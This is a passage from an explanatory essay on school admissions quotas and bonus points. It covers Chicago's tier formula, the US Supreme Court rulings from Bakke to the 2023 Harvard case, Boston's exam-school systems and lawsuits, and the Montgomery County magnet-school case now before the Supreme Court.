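The 37.5% combines changes in scores and diversity, so it should not be read as a fall in inequality between the tiers. The new rule would admit fewer pupils from Tiers 1 and 4 and more from Tier 3. The cutoffs help explain the drop in Tier 1. At Payton's average tier shares, the formula values replacing a Tier 4 pupil with a Tier 1 pupil at about 80 points of score, but the gap between the two tiers' cutoffs averaged 100. By this formula, the city was giving up too many points to admit its lowest-scoring Tier 1 pupils. A city that created the tiers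 to bring in pupils from its poorest neighbourhoods might well consider the formula wrong.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the formula. The gain fell to 9.7% of the loss from unequal tiers when Çelebi and Flynn penalised only under-representation. It was 8.7% when they weighted over- and under-representation separately, and at least 26.2% when they assumed instead that the city had chosen a single size for all four tiers.

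One of their conclusions holds for any formula of this general kind. When scores are uncertain, a quota can be the best policy only if the school fills the open seats last. Chicago fills them first, so some shrinking bonus must do better than the present rule, though possibly by very little. These estimates come from the paper's April 2024 version. Çelebi and Flynn use Chicago as their illustration again in the July 2025 version.

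### Shrinking bonuses for overlapping groups

Chicago's tiers keep the calculation simple because each pupil's bonus depends on one number. Çelebi and Flynn say that their approach can also handle overlapping groups, and give the example of a school that cares about how many women and how many poor people it admits. Such a school could add together two bonuses, each of which shrinks as the school admits more people from that group. Suppose the bonus for women starts at 20 points and falls by 2 for each woman admitted, while the bonus for low-income pupils starts at 30 and falls by 3 for each one admitted. Once the school has admitted five women and four low-income pupils, the next low-income woman gets 10 + 18 = 28 points.

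The school can no longer choose the class by ranking applicants once, because a low-income woman's bonus now depends partly on how many better-off women get in. It has to find a class that would be admitted under the bonuses that class produces. As with fixed bonuses, the school can still reach both totals while admitting hardly any low-income women.

In a citywide match, such a school may also reject a pupil it later wants to admit. *Diversity Preferences, Affirmative Action and Choice Rules* (Çelebi, 2023) attributes this problem to judging diversity by totals alone.

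The school can avoid this by giving each combination of attributes its own bonus, which shrinks as more people with that combination are admitted. A low-income woman's points then depend only on how many low-income women get in. The school then needs a separate set of bonuses for every combination, and has to decide how much it values admitting one more member of each.

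## California, Michigan and Boston: what United States courts have allowed

Courts have shaped many American admissions systems, including Chicago's, which built its tiers after courts ruled out race as a criterion. The Supreme Court struck down a racial quota in 1978 and racial bonus points in 2003, for different reasons, although quotas and bonus points can admit the same people. In 2023 it ended almost all racial preferences in college admissions. Schools can still favour applicants by income, neighbourhood or previous school, through quotas, points or, as in Boston, both at once. It is now disputed whether such criteria are lawful when officials choose them to admit more Black and Hispanic pupils.

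### Sixteen seats at Davis

In the early 1970s, the medical school of the University of California at Davis had 100 places a year and two admissions programmes, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). The regular programme rejected anyone with a grade average below 2.5 out of 4 and interviewed about one in six applicants. Each committee member then rated those interviewed from 1 to 100. The special programme filled 16 places with applicants who were both disadvantaged and members of a minority group. They did not need the 2.5 average, and the school never ranked them against the regular applicants.

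On paper, this was a quota for a combination of two attributes, but none of the many disadvantaged white people who applied through the special programme got in. It was also a set-aside, and minority students could still enter through the regular programme. Over four years, 63 minority students entered through the special programme and another 44 through the regular one.

Allan Bakke, a white applicant whom the school had rejected twice, sued. Four justices would have upheld the programme and four would have struck it down under a civil rights statute, so Justice Lewis Powell's opinion decided the case. In the excerpt published by the National Constitution Center, he objects that white applicants could compete for only 84 of the 100 seats open to minority applicants. Powell would still have let a university consider race as one factor among many, and he cited Harvard's admissions as a model.

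The court ordered Davis to admit Bakke. According to the excerpts in Street Law's *Regents of UC v. Bakke* (2020), the school had conceded that it could not prove he would have been rejected even without the special programme. A school that uses bonus points could settle such a question by re-ranking its applicants without the bonus.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the four justices who would have upheld the programme, anticipated much of the later mathematics. He saw no sensible distinction between reserving a fixed number of places and adding enough points that about that number were expected to get in. Powell replied that Davis had openly classified applicants by race, whereas a university that weighed race with other qualities deserved a presumption of good faith. Powell's reply concerns how a university treats applicants and does not answer Brennan's point about who gets in.

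Powell's objection has some force when scores change, because a bonus, unlike a set-aside, limits how far below a rejected applicant an admitted one can score. But in a year when the two policies produce the same cutoffs, a white applicant who just misses a place under one would also miss it under the other.

### Twenty points at Michigan

The University of Michigan moved from reserving places to awarding bonus points. In the mid-1990s it held back some places for applicants from underrepresented minorities, which a federal trial court later treated as the equivalent of a quota. By 1999 it was scoring applicants to its main undergraduate college on a 150-point scale, with up to 110 points for grades, test scores and other academic measures. A score of 100 guaranteed admission. Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants automatically got 20 points, as much as the difference between a 3.0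 and a 4.0 grade average.

Applicants could also get 20 points for social disadvantage, but they could not add these to the 20 points for race. Both were listed under one heading on the scoring sheet, along with athletic recruitment, and applicants could get points for only one item under that heading. A poor Black applicant therefore got the same 20 points as a rich Black applicant. In the terms of the Chilean case, Michigan's rule corresponds to counting each person towards only one quota.

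The trial court accepted the points, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected them by six votes to three in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). The majority objected that the university gave every minority applicant a fifth of the points needed for guaranteed admission "solely because of race". It held that Powell's approach required the university to consider each applicant as an individual. Staff could flag some files for closer reading, including those of residents with at least 80 points and non-residents with at least 75, but the majority considered this too rare to fix the problem.

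The size of the bonus also counted against it. Both sides agreed that Michigan admitted virtually every qualified applicant from the favoured groups, so the bonus worked much like the 300 points for scholarship pupils in Paris. Points differ from a quota in that recipients can still score too low to be admitted, but few qualified recipients at Michigan did. The court therefore had good reason to see little difference between the bonus and a set-aside.

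But its main objection was that the points were automatic, and a bonus of 5 points would have been just as automatic. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the court upheld the admissions policy of Michigan's law school, which considered race without assigning it a number. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out in dissent that each minority group's share of the law school's admissions closely followed its share of the applicants, so the disparity was close to zero, as one would expect if the school were aiming for proportional representation.

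Michigan's undergraduate college had both kinds of policy. A separate opinion in *Gratz*, reprinted in The Michigan Daily's *Admissions on Trial* (2003), notes that the university considered race for transfer students without using points, and that a court might have ruled differently on that policy.

Together, the two judgments made a preference easier to defend if nobody could say exactly how large it was. Justice David Souter complained in his dissent that this rewarded universities for hiding what they did. The judgments also barred universities from applying to race the published points that Gale and Marian favour.

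### What the ruling against Harvard ended

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which also covered the University of North Carolina, the Supreme Court struck down admissions policies that considered race without using quotas or fixed points. Both universities read applications individually and took race into account, much as Powell had recommended. The court held that their aims were too vague for judges to measure, that race worked against some applicants because places are limited, and that the policies had no end date. An applicant may still write about how race has affected their life, and a university may credit the courage or determination this reveals. The court did not decide whether military academies may consider race.

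The ruling does not forbid quotas or points as such. Courts review racial rules most strictly and rules based on sex somewhat less strictly. They normally ask only whether a rule based on income, neighbourhood, previous school or disability has a reasonable purpose. A school can therefore reserve seats for low-income pupils or give them extra points, and which it chooses makes no particular legal difference. Federal disability law does not let people without a disability sue because they lack one. A preference for pupils learning English is also neutral on its face, although an opponent could argue that it stands in for national origin.

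State law can be stricter than the Supreme Court's rulings. California banned preferences by race or sex at public universities in 1996, and Michigan did the same in 2006, both well before 2023.

### Boston's seats and points

Boston's three selective "exam schools", of which Boston Latin School is the most sought after, have used most of the policies the courts have considered. According to the *Complaint* (2025) of the Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence, a parents' group that has sued the city twice, a federal court ordered the schools in the 1970s to set aside 35% of their seats for Black and Hispanic pupils. Boston kept this set-aside after the desegregation order ended, until a judge found in 1996 that it was probably unconstitutional. The city then filled half the seats on marks and test scores and the other half under racial guidelines. An appeals court struck that down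 in 1998, and for about 20 years the schools admitted pupils on marks and test scores alone.

The pandemic made it hard to hold the entrance exam, and the city replaced the old system with a series of new ones:

| Entry year | How Boston divides the seats | Bonus for attending a high-poverty school | Bonus for unstable or public housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 20% citywide, 80% by postcode | None | None |
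| 2022–23 and 2023–24 | Eight neighbourhood tiers | 10 | 15 |
| 2024–25 | Eight tiers | Varies by tier | 15 |
| 2025–26 | Four tiers | Varies by tier | 15 |
| 2026–27 | 20% citywide, the rest by tier | None | Less than 15 |

In the first year, the schools ranked pupils on marks alone. According to the Dorchester Reporter's *New data drive review of city exam school admissions*, each postcode's places depended on how many school-age children lived there. The later system uses tiers that group census tracts by social and economic measures, as in Chicago. The exam returned for entry in 2023 and counts for 30 points out of 100, while marks count for the other 70.

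A pupil who qualifies for both bonuses cannot combine them. In an example from the Boston Public Schools fact sheet, a homeless pupil has 18.9 points for the test and 57.2 for marks, and the 15-point bonus raises the total to 91.1. Attending a high-poverty school would not raise it further.

Pupils compete only within their tier, so a bonus can move them past others in the same tier but cannot help one tier at the expense of another. If everyone in a tier gets the bonus, it changes nothing. The school bonus went to pupils at schools where at least 40% of the children were economically disadvantaged. Boston Public Schools reported that only eight of the city's public schools fell short of this threshold. The bonus was therefore close to universal for public school pupils in some neighbourhoods, and it mostly disadvantaged applicants from private schools and those eight public schools.

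It probably mattered most in the richest tiers, where many applicants had scores close to the maximum. Suppose a tier has three seats and seven applicants, four of them from high-poverty schools:

| Score before the bonus | High-poverty school | With 10 points | With 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 100, rejected | 100, admitted |
| 98 | No | 98, rejected | 98, rejected |
| 96 | No | 96, rejected | 96, rejected |
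| 94 | Yes | 104, admitted | 101.5, admitted |
| 92 | Yes | 102, admitted | 99.5, admitted |
| 91 | Yes | 101, admitted | 98.5, rejected |
| 85 | Yes | 95, rejected | 92.5, rejected |

With the 10-point bonus, the cutoff rises to 101, and a pupil with perfect marks and a perfect test score but no bonus cannot get in. Critics reported that this had happened at Boston Latin School. The coalition's complaint lists some near misses, including a Tier 7 pupil with 97.6 points who applied for entry in 2023 and a Tier 8 pupil with 98.64 who applied for 2024. Neither was eligible for a bonus, and Boston Latin School rejected both. Each got a place at another exam school. Most applicants got into one of the three exam schools, with just over 1,300 pupils applying for 976 seventh-grade seats for 2024–25.

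A quota or a bonus alone would not easily produce this result. No cutoff can exceed 100 without bonuses. If there were bonuses but no tiers, the same pupil would compete against the whole city, where fewer applicants with a bonus would score above 90 without it. As in Paris, a single bonus was too large where scores were close together.

From 2024–25, the city therefore based the school bonus on the average score gap within each tier between pupils from high-poverty schools and other pupils. In the example, the two averages are 90.5 and 98, so the bonus is 7.5 points, and the pupil with 100 gets in. This is a clear improvement, but admission depends on the gap near the cutoff, which may differ from the average. The method also needs enough applicants. In a memo, Boston Public Schools reported that the gaps for older entrants varied widely because few of them came from high-poverty schools,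 and recommended using the seventh-grade figures for them too.

According to the same memo, 29 economically disadvantaged applicants for entry in 2023 got no points from the school-based bonus, and 16 of them won a place anyway.

The tiers also caused problems. When Boston Public Schools recalculated them for 2024–25, 94 of 206 census tracts changed tier, some by up to three. The district cut the number of tiers to four the next year, partly to reduce these changes and the differences between similar neighbourhoods. Boundaries still matter, however. Two Tier 4 families in the complaint live across the street from Tier 3. Another Tier 4 pupil scored 97.12 points and missed Boston Latin School's cutoff by less than 0.3.

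In November 2025, the school committee reserved a fifth of the seats for the top performers in the whole city, removed the school bonus and reduced the housing bonus, according to WBUR's *Boston School Committee approves changes to exam school admissions* (2025). WBUR notes that fewer Black and Hispanic pupils may get in as a result. The citywide seats give a pupil with nearly perfect scores a second route into Boston Latin School, and only the housing points can now raise a cutoff above 100.

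### Two lawsuits in Boston

The coalition first sued over the postcode plan in 2021. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to block it. According to Education Week's *Federal Appeals Court Backs Socioeconomic-Based Admissions Plan for Boston ‘Exam Schools’* (2021), the judges saw no likely reason why a school that wants to make underrepresented races "less underrepresented" could not prefer valid, neutral criteria that do so.

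A newspaper then published discriminatory text messages between two members of the school committee. The trial judge withdrew his first decision, as the U.S. District Court's *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence Corp. v. The School Committee* (2021) recounts. He found that three of the seven committee members had some racial animus and that the committee had chosen the plan for its effect on racial numbers, but he let the plan stand. The First Circuit agreed in 2023, because the coalition had not shown that the plan had a disparate impact, or disproportionate effect, on white and Asian American pupils.

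The Supreme Court declined to hear *Boston Parent Coalition for Academic Excellence Corp. v. The School Committee* in December 2024. Alito (2024), joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented and called the plan "racial balancing by another name". Justice Neil Gorsuch shared some of these concerns but thought the case less pressing because Boston had already replaced the plan with tiers.

The coalition sued over the tiers in July 2025. It argued that the tiers put most white pupils into one tier, where they competed mainly with each other, and that white pupils' share of admissions had fallen below their share of applicants three years in a row. Civil rights groups sought to join the case on the city's side. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant-Intervenors’ Proposed Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues on their behalf that race-neutral ways of finding qualified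 pupils further the constitutional promise of equal opportunity.

Judge William Young dismissed the suit in March 2026. According to LCW's *Court Dismisses Challenge to Boston Exam School Admissions Policy* (2026), he considered himself bound by the First Circuit's earlier ruling, which he read as comparing the students admitted with all the city's school-age children rather than with the applicants. He did not decide the other arguments. The coalition has appealed.

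The choice of comparison can decide such a case. Suppose white pupils are 30% of the applicants and 15% of the city's children, and a new rule cuts their share of places from 40% to 25%. They have lost 15 percentage points compared with the old rule. They are now underrepresented by 5 points relative to the applicant pool, the comparison behind the disparity figures used by Gale and Marian, but overrepresented by 10 relative to the city's children. The coalition's figures for Boston show a similar pattern. K-12 Dive reports its lawyers' claim that the postcode plan reduced the white share from 40% to 31% and the Asian American share from 21% to 18%. Those two groups still held about half the places, in a city where more than two thirds of school-age children are Black or Latino.

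### The case before the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has agreed to decide part of this question in a case about magnet schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The county used to choose pupils for four selective middle-school programmes by marks, an aptitude test and teachers' recommendations. In 2017 it began comparing test scores only among pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. At one programme, the Asian American share of those invited fell from 45.6% to 31.5%, according to the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) by the Association for Education Fairness, the parents' group that sued.

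During the pandemic, the county switched to a lottery among pupils who score in the top 15% on a standardized test, again compared with pupils at similar schools. The parents say that pupils at the richest schools had to reach the 93rd percentile district-wide to enter the science lottery, while those at the poorest needed only the 60th. These separate cutoffs for each group of schools have the same effect as bonus points, although the final choice among qualified pupils is random.

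*Village of Arlington Heights* (1977) requires anyone who challenges a neutral rule as racial discrimination to show a discriminatory purpose. The parents lost because Asian American pupils still won a larger share of the places than their share of the applicants. The parents argue that this comparison lets officials set a racial target, reach it through a proxy and then cite the racial balance as their defence. They say a successful group could lose places to deliberate discrimination until its share of the places fell to its share of the applicants, without any court examining the officials' motives. They also argue that the Constitution protects individuals, so a rejected pupil should not have to show that enough others of the same race were rejected too.

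Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that appeals courts agree that a challenger must prove both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect. The board says the lottery had an obvious race-neutral purpose, because the county could not safely hold its aptitude test during the pandemic. Under the lottery, the Asian American share of those selected fell at two of the four schools and rose at the other two. The board also cites *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), in which the Supreme Court found challengers unlikely to prove a racial motive despite officials' hostile remarks, because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation.

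Appeals courts differ on how a challenger can prove an effect. In 2024, the Second Circuit let a challenge to New York's Discovery Program proceed even though Asian American admissions had risen in some years. The city had limited eligibility to pupils at high-poverty schools, which excluded some Asian American pupils from a fifth of the seats. The Third Circuit took a similar view of Philadelphia's admissions in February 2026.

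Both ways of measuring the effect have a serious weakness. Comparing a group's share of places with its share under the previous rule assumes that each group is entitled to its old share, so almost any reform would count as harming someone. Comparing it with the group's share of applicants avoids this problem, but would excuse officials who deliberately reduced a group's share of places, as long as it did not fall below the group's share of applicants. A court could consider whether the rule made admission harder for particular pupils and still require strong proof that officials intended this because of race.

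On October 19, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide the narrow question in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) of whether challengers must show that a group as a whole suffered "relative to its share of the applicant pool". The parents' brief is due on December 10 and the county's on January 19, 2027. Even if the court keeps the applicant-pool test, the Boston coalition might benefit, since it alleges that white pupils' share of places fell below their share of applicants.

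After a ruling for the parents, neutral criteria would still be lawful unless challengers proved a racial purpose, but lawsuits could become more common. In *Supreme Court case could affect admissions reforms for NYC specialized schools* (Sundaram, 2026), Richard Kahlenberg, a researcher who opposes racial preferences but supports economic ones, says it could become easier to sue over economic preferences too. Dean McGee of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the parents, replies that reform could continue if officials stopped pursuing racial goals.

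The same quota or bonus could therefore be lawful in one city and unlawful in another, depending on why officials adopted it. A school that reserves seats for low-income pupils because it wants more low-income pupils faces little legal risk under either outcome. Chicago faces more risk because its officials wanted the tiers to keep the schools racially diverse.
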